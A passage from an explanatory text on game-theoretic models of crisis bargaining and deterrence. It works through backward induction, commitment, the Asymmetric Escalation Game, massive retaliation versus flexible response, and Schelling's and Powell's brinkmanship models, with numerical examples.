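The proof has two parts. The first shows that the procedure finds a best move at every decision point. A decision point one move from the end has finitely many branches, so one of them gives the mover a payoff at least as high as any other. Now suppose we have solved every subgame that lasts at most k moves, and consider one that lasts k + 1. Each branch from its starting point leads to an ending or to a subgame we have already solved, so each branch has a known value, and again one of them is at least as good as the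 rest. Repeating this step takes us back to the start of any finite tree.

We then need to show that the result is an equilibrium in every subgame. The procedure guarantees only that no player can gain by changing one choice, but a player might gain by changing several at once. Suppose a player does this, and look at the changed choice that comes latest in the tree. Everything after it follows the original plan, under which the original choice was the best one available, so undoing this change can't lower the player's payoff. We can undo the next latest change in the same way, and so on, until the player is back to its original strategy with a payoff at least as high as before. So the changes can't have been an improvement.

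Backward induction requires a finite game. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, points out that a game with infinitely long sequences of moves has no end to start from. A player with infinitely many options might also have no best one. For example, a state that can demand any share of a territory short of the whole has no largest demand.

The theorem doesn't mean that sensible players would always reach the solution. Battigalli thinks the usual justification for backward induction depends on questionable assumptions about how players interpret unexpected moves.

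### Ties

The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there can be more if a player is indifferent between two of its options. Suppose that war is worth −10 to the challenger, the same as backing down, and −12 to the defender. If the challenger would back down, the defender resists and the status quo survives. If the challenger would attack, the defender gives way and the challenger gets 10. Both pairs of strategies are subgame-perfect equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. The challenger could also randomize, attacking with probability q. Resisting is then worth −12q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 22q to the defender, compared with −10 for giving way, so the defender resists if q is below 10/11, or about 91%, and gives way if it is above.

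Some ties do not create additional equilibria. Battigalli's test considers, for each pair of endings, the last decision point from which play could still reach both. If the player who moves there is never indifferent between the two endings, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique. In the demand game, the defender could value war and the status quo equally without creating another equilibrium, because only the challenger chooses between a path to war and the status quo.

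Other ties arise from the situation itself. In one of Slantchev's examples, a player proposes how to divide two indivisible units, and the other player accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get nothing, so a player offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and refusing. The proposer asks for both units if the other player would accept that offer, and for only one if it would refuse. The gain from an ultimatum that demands everything can therefore depend entirely on what the target does when it is indifferent.

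We find all the solutions in pure strategies by running the procedure once for every way of breaking the ties. Some authors instead add a rule, for example that an indifferent player always accepts. The rule is convenient, but it becomes part of the model and needs justification like any other assumption.

### Chicken with one side moving first

Simultaneous Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria and no way to choose between them. If the challenger moves first and the defender sees its move, there is only one solution. After the challenger escalates, the defender gets −5 by escalating and −1 by holding back, so it holds back. After the challenger holds back, the defender gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back, so it escalates. The challenger therefore gets 1 by escalating and −1 by holding back, so it escalates and wins.

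The defender's strategy is to do the opposite of whatever the challenger does, which is not deterrence. Slantchev notes that the defender can't credibly threaten to punish escalation or promise to reward restraint. The classic deterrent strategy, escalating only if the challenger does, is never the defender's best reply, because matching the challenger's escalation leads to disaster and matching its restraint gives up an easy win.

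Leaving your opponent with the last choice works in Chicken, but Slantchev warns against turning this into a general rule. In the demand game, it works for the defender when the challenger is soft, because the challenger then has to choose between war and a humiliating retreat. If the challenger is hard, it leads to war.

The payoffs in Chicken are symmetric, so the defender would win if it moved first. Because the order of moves alone decides who wins, someone applying the model to a real confrontation needs evidence that one side made an irreversible move before the other side acted.

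### Giving up the option to retreat

Suppose that the soft challenger in the demand game can give up the option of backing down before it decides whether to make its demand, perhaps by giving an irrevocable order to attack if the defender refuses. If it keeps the option, the game goes on as before and it gets 0. If it gives the option up, resistance leads to war, which is worth −12 to the defender, so the defender gives way and takes −10. The challenger then makes its demand and gets 10. It therefore gives up the option of backing down, even though war is still its worst outcome.

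An extra option can't hurt someone who is deciding alone and will still want the same things later, because they can ignore it. In a game, though, other players can react to the option, and as Schelling put it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The defender resists the ordinary soft challenger only because it expects the challenger to retreat, so the challenger would win if it had no option of retreating.

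The defender can use the same tactic. In an example in Slantchev's 2008 notes, the Red Army holds Stalingrad with a single bridge behind it, and the German army is deciding whether to attack. Each side values holding the city at 1, losing it without a fight at 0, and a battle at −1. With the bridge intact, the Red Army would retreat if attacked, since 0 is better than −1, so the Germans attack and take the city. If the Red Army first blows up the bridge, an attack means a battle, and the Germans stay away. The Red Army gets 1 instead of 0 by destroying its own escape route. (This is a textbook story. The real German army did attack.)

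Cutting off an opponent's retreat is a mistake. Slantchev mentions the Trojans, who tried to burn the Greeks' ships. Burning them would only have made the Greeks fight harder. In the demand game, a defender that cut off the soft challenger's retreat would be defeated instead of keeping the status quo.

Commitment depends on several conditions that are hard to meet in practice. Schelling's main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even at a price of $16,001, the house would now cost him more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and can't undo it, for instance by paying the third party a small sum to cancel it.

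Schelling suggests that governments sometimes do something similar before negotiations by making public statements that stir up opinion at home, so that they can't make concessions. He adds that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in how far public opinion can bind them. It is never entirely clear how binding such a commitment is, and a government that misjudges what the other side is able to concede may cause the talks to break down.

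If both sides can commit themselves, both may do so. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, with each offer becoming final once signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. The equivalent in Chicken is that both sides simultaneously give up the option of holding back, which leads to −5, −5. We can't solve that version by backward induction, because neither side sees the other's move before making its own.

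If the defender in sequential Chicken can visibly commit itself before the challenger moves, the result is reversed. The challenger then gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it holds back, so it holds back and the defender gets 1. For this reason Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to moving first.

He distinguishes this from a threat, which commits a player to a reaction rather than a fixed action. If the defender could bind itself to copy the challenger, the challenger would get −5 from escalating and 0 from holding back, so neither side would escalate. People usually have this outcome in mind when they talk about deterrence. But a defender that could bind itself to any strategy would do better to commit to escalating whatever the challenger does, which is worth 1 to it instead of 0. So in Chicken, the power to commit tends to produce a winner rather than mutual restraint.

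A player can also commit itself by paying costs early. In a second version of Rasmusen's lawsuit game, the plaintiff pays its lawyer in advance with no refund. Going to trial then costs it nothing extra, so its threat to do so is credible and the defendant settles. Suppose the soft challenger can likewise pay 3 of its war costs in advance by mobilising its army. War is still worth −12 in total, but backing down is now worth −10 − 3 = −13, so the challenger would attack. The defender therefore gives way, and the challenger ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. Any advance payment above 2 makes the threat to attack credible, and any payment below 10 leaves the challenger better off than the status quo.

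The target can do the same if it acts first. A defender that has already paid 3 of its own war costs gets −13 by giving way and −12 by fighting, so it would resist. The challenger therefore makes no demand, and the defender loses 3 instead of 10. Rasmusen compares companies that keep lawyers on salary to discourage nuisance suits with countries that pay for armies even when no aggressor attacks.

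When a player might be able to commit itself, Rasmusen recommends adding the commitment to the tree as an earlier move, rather than accepting Nash equilibria that aren't subgame-perfect. The modeller then has to say which commitments are possible and when a player can make them. Accepting every Nash equilibrium would let all the players make any threat they liked.

### Unreached choices and the path of play

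A solution to the game with the soft challenger must state what the challenger would do if resisted. The answer "the challenger makes no demand and the defender resists" leaves this out, so it fits two of the Nash equilibria, only one of which is subgame-perfect.

Osborne agrees with readers who think "strategy" is the wrong word for a plan that includes choices the player cannot face if they follow it. He suggests reading it as a plan that also covers what the player will do after their own mistakes: "I will not make a demand, but if I somehow do and the defender resists, I will back down."

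The other common error is to give only the outcome, here the status quo. Rasmusen distinguishes the equilibrium, which is a full set of strategies, from the equilibrium path, which is the sequence of moves the players actually make. Two crises can have the same path but different equilibria. With the soft challenger and war payoffs of −12, −12, the status quo survives because the challenger would back down if resisted. With war payoffs of −1, −5, both sides are hard, and the status quo survives because a demand would lead to war, which the challenger likes less than peace.

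Neither challenger makes a demand, so an observer would see the same calm in both cases. But the two would behave differently if an official issued a demand without permission. When the defender resisted, the soft challenger would retreat and the hard one would go to war. They would also behave differently if the defender neglected its army until war was worth −15 to it. The hard challenger would then make its demand and the defender would give way, while the soft challenger would still make no demand.

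## A game with two levels of force

The demand game has only one kind of war, so it can't show why some conflicts stay limited and others don't. The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour use a larger tree for this purpose, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, which they develop at length in their book *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). It has two levels of force, limited and all-out, with one of Schelling's clear thresholds between them. A player that crosses the threshold escalates. The game is asymmetric because only the challenger wants to change the status quo. Play goes as follows:

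1. The challenger makes a demand or leaves the status quo in place, which ends the game.
2. The defender concedes, which ends the game, responds in kind with limited force, or escalates.
3. After a limited response, the challenger either stops, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalates. If the defender has escalated, the challenger either gives way or escalates too, which means all-out conflict.
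4. If the challenger has escalated after a limited response, the defender either gives way or escalates too, which again means all-out conflict.

The tree has five decision points, since the challenger's second move can come after either a limited response or an escalation. It has six endings, one of which, all-out conflict, appears in two places. Kilgour and Zagare illustrate the game with these payoffs:

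| Ending | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 60 | 100 |
| Defender concedes at once | 100 | 50 |
| Limited conflict | 40 | 60 or 40 |
| Challenger escalates and wins | 45 | 20 |
| Defender escalates and wins | 20 | 90 |
| All-out conflict | 25 or 0 | 30 or 0 |

As in the demand game, only the order of the payoffs matters, and most of that order is fixed. The challenger likes an immediate concession best and the defender likes the status quo best. Both prefer the status quo to a limited conflict and a limited conflict to an all-out one. The defender would also rather win by escalating than concede, so even a defender that dreads war will escalate if it is sure the challenger will back down.

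These assumptions make every retaliatory threat in the game capable, meaning it would hurt its target if carried out, but not necessarily credible. Kilgour and Zagare suggest that Britain's threat to defend Belgium in 1914 may have been capable but was not credible, because the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, didn't think Britain would fight.

Credibility depends on three comparisons that Kilgour and Zagare leave open, which is why three cells in the table contain two numbers:

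- Once the defender has escalated, does the challenger prefer all-out conflict to giving way, which is worth 20?
- Does the defender prefer limited conflict to conceding, which is worth 50?
- Once the challenger has escalated, does the defender prefer all-out conflict to giving way, which is worth 20?

The first comparison determines whether the challenger is hard or soft. The other two determine whether the defender is hard or soft at each level, which gives four types of defender. We name the limited level first, so a hard/soft defender would fight a limited war but not a larger one. A soft/hard defender would rather concede than fight a limited war, but if it were already in one and the challenger escalated, it would escalate too. Kilgour and Zagare's example of softness at the limited level is the Eisenhower administration's reluctance to fight land wars in Asia.

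### Two pairings solved in full

Two types of challenger and four types of defender make eight pairings. The table shows backward induction for two of them.

| Decision | Hard challenger, hard/soft defender | Soft challenger, soft/soft defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, if the challenger escalates after a limited response | Gives way (20 beats 0) | Gives way (20 beats 0) |
| Challenger, after a limited response | Escalates (45 beats 40) | Escalates (45 beats 40) |
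| Challenger, if the defender escalates | Escalates too (25 beats 20) | Gives way (20 beats 0) |
| Defender, after a demand | Concedes (50 beats 20 and 0) | Escalates (90 beats 50 and 20) |
| Challenger, at the start | Makes the demand (100 beats 60) | Makes no demand (60 beats 20) |
| Payoffs | 100, 50 | 60, 100 |

The hard/soft defender prefers a limited war, which is worth 60 to it, to conceding, which is worth 50. But the challenger knows that the defender would give way if the fighting grew, so it would answer a limited response by escalating, and the defender would end up with 20. If the defender escalated immediately, the hard challenger would follow and the defender would get 0. The defender therefore concedes without a fight, even though its threat to fight a limited war is credible in the sense that it prefers that war to conceding.

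This result depends on the challenger's preference for winning by escalation (45) over a limited conflict (40). If escalation did the challenger enough harm to lower the 45 to 35, it would stop after a limited response. The defender would then fight, so the challenger would expect 40 instead of 60 and wouldn't make the demand. Kilgour and Zagare consider players that are eager to escalate because they find it more interesting when a conflict between such players stays limited.

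In the other pairing, neither side wants to fight at any level, and the status quo survives. If the challenger made a demand, the defender would escalate, because it knows that the challenger would then give way. But if the defender instead thought there was an even chance that the challenger was hard, escalating would be worth only (90 + 0) / 2 = 45 to it, so it would do better to concede for 50.

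### All eight pairings

Each pairing has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, with these results:

| Defender's type | Soft challenger | Hard challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Hard/hard | Status quo; the defender would escalate | Status quo; the defender would fight a limited war |
| Hard/soft | Status quo; the defender would escalate | Defender concedes |
| Soft/hard | Status quo; the defender would escalate | Defender concedes |
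| Soft/soft | Status quo; the defender would escalate | Defender concedes |

The status quo survives in five pairings and the defender concedes in three. Against a soft challenger, the defender's type makes no difference, because escalating gives every defender its second-best ending. Zagare argues that research on deterrence often goes wrong by considering only the defender's threats. Researchers who ignored the challenger's type would take a soft/soft defender at peace as proof that credible threats don't matter, and one forced to concede as proof that they do.

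To deter a hard challenger, the defender has to be hard at both levels. The challenger would then stop after a limited response, because a limited war is worth 40 to it and all-out conflict only 25. The defender can therefore count on the war staying limited and is willing to fight it. The challenger prefers the status quo to a limited war.

### What a second level adds

We can see what the second level adds by removing it. In *Game Theory: Modeling Interstate Conflict*, Quackenbush and Zagare solve a game with two moves. One state chooses whether to make a demand, and if it does, the other concedes or fights. Suppose we use the payoffs above and make limited conflict the only kind of war. A defender that is soft at that level gets 50 from conceding and 40 from fighting, so it concedes, and the challenger makes its demand. A hard defender gets 60 from fighting, so it fights rather than concede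 for 50, and the challenger leaves the status quo alone.

Restoring the second level changes the outcome in three of the eight pairings. It helps the soft/hard and soft/soft defenders against a soft challenger, because they would concede in the two-move game but can now escalate to a level where the challenger won't follow. It harms the hard/soft defender against a hard challenger, because the challenger would have faced a limited war and can now threaten a larger one.

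Strategists call an advantage of this last kind escalation dominance, meaning that one side can raise a conflict to a level at which the other can't or won't compete. In *NATO, Rational Escalation and Flexible Response*, Zagare (1992) extended a related model of mutual deterrence to three levels. He again found that escalation dominance at any level usually makes the status quo less stable, and that the last level is the best guide to whether the status quo will survive. He also found that whether it is wise to remove a level, as an arms control treaty might do, depends on whose threats are credible at the end, and the three pairings above show why.

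Kilgour and Zagare contrast their game with one-level games, in which they say the status quo isn't an equilibrium if neither side has a credible threat. This is true of the two-move game but not of Slantchev's demand game, which also has only one level of force. In both larger games, the defender benefits because the challenger would back down at a later decision. A second level of force is one way to create such a decision.

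### Massive retaliation and flexible response

In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration relied on the threat of nuclear escalation to deter Soviet aggression in Europe and elsewhere, a policy known as massive retaliation. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called reaching the verge of war without getting into one "the necessary art." *Modeling Massive Retaliation*, a chapter in Zagare and Kilgour's book, opens with this remark and places the policy in an all-or-nothing school of strategy. It traces that school to the Swiss military writer Henri Jomini and his belief in the decisive use of superior force. A rival school held that states should prepare to fight limited wars.

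Critics such as William Kaufmann and Henry Kissinger said that the policy left the United States with a choice between all-out nuclear war and surrender. As the chapter *Modeling Flexible Response* recounts, they wanted stronger conventional forces backed by tactical nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration pursued these changes from 1961 under the name flexible response, which NATO formally adopted in 1967 after a long debate.

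In the game, a defender that relies on massive retaliation is soft/hard, since it has no limited response that it would prefer to conceding. Against a soft challenger this is enough. Against a hard one, the defender gets 50 by conceding, 40 by responding in kind and 30 by escalating, so it concedes. Being hard at the all-out level means that the defender would fight on if the challenger escalated, but massive retaliation requires it to start an all-out war over a limited demand.

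Flexible response is an attempt to turn the soft/hard defender into a hard/hard one. If better conventional forces raise the value of a limited war to the defender from 40 to anything above 50, the defender will fight instead of conceding, and the hard challenger will not challenge the status quo. But the threat at the higher level has to stay credible. If the Soviet Union concluded that the United States would fight a conventional war but give way if it became nuclear, the United States would be a hard/soft defender and would have to concede despite its stronger army.

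So the dispute was partly about whether the Soviet Union would back down rather than fight an all-out war. Anyone who expected it to back down could consistently defend massive retaliation and regard extra conventional forces as a waste of money, while anyone who expected it to fight had good reason to want a credible limited response as well.

The case against massive retaliation also depends on what the challenger demands. Kilgour and Zagare assume that the defender always prefers conceding to all-out conflict, which is plausible if the demand concerns an ally. If the challenger wanted part of the defender's own territory, the defender might value both conceding and a limited war at less than the 30 it gets from all-out conflict. The defender would then escalate even against a hard challenger. That challenger would get 25 instead of 60, so it would not make the demand. In *Limited war,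 crisis escalation, and extended deterrence*, another chapter of the book, Zagare and Kilgour likewise say that threats of all-out war may deter a direct attack but are harder to use to protect third parties.

The assumption that all-out conflict has the same payoffs whoever escalates first also works against massive retaliation. In *Assessing Competing Defense Postures* (1995), Zagare and Kilgour credit Harrison Wagner with pointing this out and accept that real states would probably rather escalate first, but they kept the assumption to make the mathematics manageable. With the payoffs above, a modest advantage to escalating first changes the result. If the hard challenger valued all-out conflict at 15 instead of 25 when the defender had escalated first, it would give way, because giving way is worth 20. Every defender would then escalate in response to a demand, and the status quo would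 survive in all eight pairings.

The same article's results are also less favourable to flexible response than the solution with known types. Zagare and Kilgour find that limited forces add little to deterrence when neither side is sure whether the other would fight an all-out war. They find that a policy of no first use might help, but only under rare conditions, and that forces meant for fighting a war at the higher level would not.

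### Why nobody fights when types are known

In all eight pairings, the game ends with either the status quo or an immediate concession. As in the demand game, the challenger can always keep the status quo, and here the only ending it likes better is an immediate concession. Since it knows the defender's type, it never makes a demand that would lead to conflict or a victory that required escalation.

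The absence of war therefore follows mostly from the assumption that the defender's threats would hurt the challenger. The tree is still useful because it shows which defenders would benefit from carrying out those threats, but the result isn't evidence that well-informed states don't fight. Even with capable threats, fighting becomes possible if the players don't know each other's types. Zagare uses that version of the game to explain the outbreak of the First World War and the resolution of the Cuban missile crisis.

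The result also changes if the challenger prefers a limited conflict to the status quo. Suppose that the status quo is worth 30 to the challenger instead of 60, and everything else stays the same. The defender's replies don't change, because they don't depend on how the challenger values the status quo. A soft challenger still makes no demand, since the defender would escalate and leave it with 20. A hard challenger still wins a concession from the three defenders that conceded before. But it now also makes a demand of a hard/hard defender, which responds with limited force, because the limited conflict gives the challenger 40 and the status quo only 30. Neither side escalates further.

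Only one of the eight pairings changes, so a threat that doesn't hurt is necessary but not sufficient for a limited conflict between players who know each other's types. The defender must also be willing to fight at the lower level, and its threat at the higher level must be credible enough to stop the challenger from escalating.

All-out conflict requires more than a dissatisfied challenger. After a limited response, the challenger would escalate to all-out conflict only if it preferred that to limited conflict. The defender would escalate to all-out conflict immediately only if it preferred that to conceding. Kilgour and Zagare's assumptions rule out both preferences.

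### Prussia and Austria in 1866

Kilgour and Zagare's example of a limited conflict between informed players is the Seven Weeks' War of 1866, in which Prussia defeated Austria. Prussia had breech-loading rifles and used its railways to bring overwhelming force against the Austrians, who still had muzzle-loaders. A limited war was therefore attractive to the Prussian minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, and Austria's threat to resist couldn't deter him.

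Prussia had reason to avoid a larger war, because France had threatened to defend Austria's integrity. Kilgour and Zagare consider this threat credible and capable, and they think it helps explain why Bismarck offered Austria generous terms after his decisive victory at Königgrätz, against the advice of the Prussian general staff. In the game, Prussia corresponds to a challenger that prefers a limited conflict to the status quo but stops when escalation would bring all-out conflict.

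The threat to resist at the lower level came from Austria, and the threat at the higher level from France. A two-player game has to treat Austria and France as a single hard/hard defender. A fuller model would give France its own moves, especially because Bismarck might have tried to keep it out by offering concessions.

It is also doubtful that Austria knew how badly the war would go. Kilgour and Zagare acknowledge that Prussia had private information about its military advantages, but they think the example still works because Prussia, the challenger, was well informed. That explains Prussia's decision to start the war but not Austria's decision to fight it. The hard/hard defender responds in kind because it values a limited war at 60 and conceding at 50. Had Austria known what Prussia knew, it might have valued the war at 40, and in the model it would then have conceded. So the example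 is better evidence that a credible threat at a higher level of force can keep a war limited than that two fully informed states would have fought one.

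## Adding the risk of accidental war

Two nuclear powers that could each destroy the other, even after absorbing a first strike, are both soft when it comes to all-out war, so neither can credibly threaten to start one. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) asks how either state can still use its arsenal to put pressure on the other.

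Schelling pointed out that a state that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still credibly take a step that might lead to one. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, because he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat, he creates a small but real danger for both of them, and the other may well decide to row.

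The threat works because the threatener does not fully control the final decision. If a government says only that it might retaliate and keeps the choice for itself, its opponent may guess that it will choose not to. Schelling's uncertainty has to come from something the government does not fully control, such as a false alarm, a misreading of the other side's intentions, or a decision that depends on which officials are in the room. He therefore pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to, rather than a cliff edge that a person goes over only by choosing to jump.

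On this view, a limited war pressures an opponent partly because it might grow, so even a force that would probably lose can deter. Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

### How much risk to threaten

Schelling also calculated how large such a threat should be. Suppose the target gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat safely, and −X if disaster follows. If defiance leads to disaster with probability π, its expected payoff is (1 − π) − πX. This is below 0, the payoff from complying, when π is greater than 1 / (1 + X). If X is 9, any risk above 10% makes complying the better choice.

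Threatening a larger risk than deterrence requires is worse for the threatener because threats sometimes fail. The target may not understand the threat, or may be one of the few opponents that nothing would deter. Suppose threats fail one time in ten, and that the threatener values compliance at 1, disaster at −50 and making no threat at 0. A threat of certain disaster is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, which is worse than making no threat. A threat with an 11% risk of disaster deters the same opponents and is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.11 × 50 = 0.35.

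The case for small risks is even stronger when the aim is to make an opponent undo something it has already done. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if it hits the wrong number. Nobody can stop it until the opponent complies, so the threatener also faces the danger while it waits. If compliance takes ten days, the total risk of war is about 10% with a daily risk of 1%, and about 65% with a daily risk of 10%.

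### Chance moves in the tree

We can represent the risk of accidental war in a game tree by putting a chance move after each escalation. With probability r, accidental war breaks out and the game ends. Otherwise, play continues. Both players see what happens, so the game still has perfect information, and we can solve it by backward induction, replacing each chance move with its expected payoffs.

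Consider a player at the last step of a crisis. It can back down, which is worth B, or escalate and win W if there is no disaster, which is worth D. Escalating is better if

(1 − r)W + rD > B.

Rearranging gives W − B > r(W − D), so the player escalates only if

r < (W − B) / (W − D).

The right-hand side is the player's critical risk, which Powell calls the state's resolve. It rises when prevailing is worth more or backing down is worse, and falls when disaster is worse. If prevailing is worth 10 and backing down −10, a player that values disaster at −80 will run a risk of up to 20/90, or about 22%. A player that values disaster at −100 will run a risk of only up to 20/110, or about 18%.

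Now take a crisis with three steps, each more dangerous than the one before:

1. The challenger leaves the status quo in place, worth 0 to both sides, or makes a challenge, with a 10% risk of disaster.
2. The defender submits or escalates, with a 20% risk.
3. The challenger backs down or escalates, with a 30% risk. If there is no disaster, the defender has no steps left and has to submit.

The outcome depends on how bad disaster is for each side:

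| Disaster (challenger, defender) | Step 3: challenger | Step 2: defender | Step 1: challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −80, −100 | Backs down (−10 beats −17) | Submits (−10 beats −12) | Challenges (1 beats 0) |
| −100, −100 | Backs down (−10 beats −23) | Submits (−10 beats −12) | No challenge (0 beats −1) |
| −80, −80 | Backs down (−10 beats −17) | Escalates (−8 beats −10) | No challenge (0 beats −29.6) |

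In the top row, escalating at the last step is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−80) = −17 to the challenger, so it would back down. The defender knows this, but forcing the retreat would mean running a 20% risk of disaster, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12 is worse than submitting. The challenge is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−80) = 1 to the challenger, which goes ahead despite a 10% chance of a disaster that neither side chose. The earlier trees couldn't produce this result with these preferences, because in them war happened only if one side wanted to fight.

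In the bottom row, the defender would resist. The challenger would face a 10% risk of accidental war, then a 20% risk, and would then back down. Its expected payoff would be 0.1 × (−80) + 0.9 × [0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × (−10)] = −29.6.

The top two rows differ only in how much disaster would hurt the challenger, so they also show what a partial missile defence might do. If the challenger's defences reduce its loss from −100 to −80, it makes a challenge it would otherwise have avoided, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10%. Powell likewise argued that the defences the United States planned in the early 2000s would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the country unless they were extremely effective, because the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis.

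Making each step safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose better safeguards halve all three risks, and disaster is worth −100 to both sides. The challenger would now escalate at the last step, because the 15% risk is below its limit of 18%. The defender would therefore submit, and a challenge would be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5 to the challenger. So the challenger would make a challenge that it would not have made with the original risks, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 5%.

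### Why known resolve prevents a contest

Neither side escalates in response to the other's escalation in any of these cases. In general, a player that will eventually back down gains nothing by escalating before it does so, since it suffers the same loss later and risks disaster on the way. A defender that is going to lose therefore submits at its first opportunity, and a challenger that is going to lose never starts.

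Powell makes this argument for a crisis in which the risk grows from zero as time passes. He adds that it holds even if the two states don't know each other's exact resolve, as long as both know which is more resolute. The less resolute state then gives way before any risk has built up. A brinkmanship crisis therefore requires uncertainty about which state would hold out longer.

### When the more resolved side loses

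Powell had analysed that uncertainty in two earlier articles, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). Both treat a crisis as bargaining in which states take turns either quitting or holding on and accepting a greater risk. In the 1988 model, neither state knows the other's resolve.

In Powell's 1987 model, the state with the weakest resolve sometimes wins such a contest, though many strategists had assumed that the more resolved side would. Some states are also more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. In the 1988 model, a state may become less likely to win as its resolve increases, and clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

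The three-step crisis can show how a less resolved side wins. The risks are still 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and disaster is worth −70 to the defender, so its critical risk is 25 per cent. The challenger is either cautious, with disaster worth −80 and a critical risk of 22 per cent, or bold, with disaster worth −50 and a critical risk of 33 per cent, and only the challenger knows which it is.

A cautious challenger would back down at the last step, so escalating against it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−70) = −6 to the defender, which is better than the −10 from submitting. A bold challenger would escalate again, giving the defender an expected payoff of −36.4. If b is the probability that the challenger is bold, the defender escalates only if −6(1 − b) − 36.4b > −10, so b must be below about 13%.

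Suppose b is 20%. The defender submits to any challenge, so both kinds of challenger make one. The cautious challenger wins even though its critical risk, 22%, is lower than the defender's, 25%. The defender would have resisted, and won, if it had known the challenger was cautious.

Now suppose b is only 5%. If every challenger made a demand, the defender would escalate, and cautious challengers would regret it. If only bold challengers made demands, the defender would always submit, and cautious challengers would want to make demands too. In equilibrium, bold challengers always make a demand, cautious challengers do so about 35% of the time, and the defender escalates in about 3% of the crises. Both sides therefore sometimes escalate, which never happens when resolve is known.

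The 2003 article has a simpler version, in which each state decides in advance how much risk it will bear before it quits. Powell compares this to an auction. The higher bidder wins, but both sides pay the lower bid, because both have run that risk by the time one quits. A state bids more if it is more resolved or its adversary thinks it is, and less if it thinks its adversary is tough. A state with a resolve of 20% that thinks its adversary is tough can therefore bid less than one with a resolve of 15% that does not. States also bid cautiously. In Powell's main illustration, where each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, a state with a resolve of 10% bids only about 1.5%.

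Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about resolve. They define it as a state's payoff from war, W, and show that a more resolved type of state takes greater risks and expects to do better in any game where the two sides compete only by raising the danger. The proof doesn't depend on who moves when. Suppose the high-resolve type ends up with a probability of war π_H and an expected payoff v_H from everything else, and the low-resolve type with π_L and v_L. Neither can gain by copying the other, so

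π_H W_H + v_H ≥ π_L W_H + v_L

π_L W_L + v_L ≥ π_H W_L + v_H.

Adding the two inequalities gives (π_H − π_L)(W_H − W_L) ≥ 0. Since W_H is greater than W_L, the more resolved type runs at least as much risk. It also does at least as well as the low type, because it could copy that type and suffer less if war came.

This comparison is between two types of the same state, not two opponents, so a less resolved state can still beat a more resolved opponent. In the example with b at 20%, the bold challenger expects 4 and the cautious one 1, as the theorem requires. Powell's finding that greater resolve can lower a state's expected payoff is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The difference may arise partly because his measure of resolve also rises when losing becomes worse for a state, which lowers its payoff whenever it loses.

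### Nalebuff's neutrality result

The economist Barry Nalebuff showed in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) that the speed at which danger builds in a crisis does not change the total risk states run in equilibrium. According to Powell, this is because states care about risk and not about time, so they quit sooner if the danger grows faster. For example, a state that will accept a 6% risk holds out for about six days if the danger grows by one percentage point a day and about two days if it grows by three.

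The result depends on states being able to stop at exactly the risk they choose. They can't do this in the three-step tree, because each step has a fixed size. Halving the risks there led to a challenge where the peaceful status quo had previously held. Whether safeguards against accidents reduce the danger in these models depends on how finely governments can control the risk they take. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) builds a related dynamic model of the Cuban missile crisis.

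### Military power and risk

Military power hardly matters in the models described so far, because a state wins by accepting more risk than its opponent. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), using more force makes a challenger more likely to win but also makes the conflict more likely to get out of control. The main result is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolved side.

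In an invented example, a challenger can send a small force or a large one. Winning is worth 10 to either side, and losing or conceding is worth −10. Disaster is worth −80 to the challenger, −40 to a resolute defender and −100 to an irresolute one.

| | Small force | Large force |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster if the defender fights | 2% | 10% |
| Challenger's chance of winning if there is no disaster | 60% | 80% |
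| Resolute defender | Fights (−2.76 beats −10) | Fights (−9.4 beats −10) |
| Irresolute defender | Fights (−3.96 beats −10) | Concedes (−10 beats −15.4) |
| Challenger's payoff if the defender fights | 0.36 | −2.6 |

The large force wins without a fight against an irresolute defender but leads to a dangerous war against a resolute one. It is the better choice only if the probability that the defender is resolute is below about 77%. If the large force carried a risk of 11% instead of 10%, the cut-off would fall to about 72%, and the challenger would choose the small force more often. This resembles what strategists call the stability–instability paradox, in which the danger of nuclear war makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely. Powell's model produces the paradox when the trade-off between power and risk becomes sharper.

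*Threading the Needle* (2025) applies the trade-off to conventional threats against nuclear-armed states. It argues that a challenger needs a limited option that can succeed militarily while keeping the risk of escalation at a level the challenger can tolerate.

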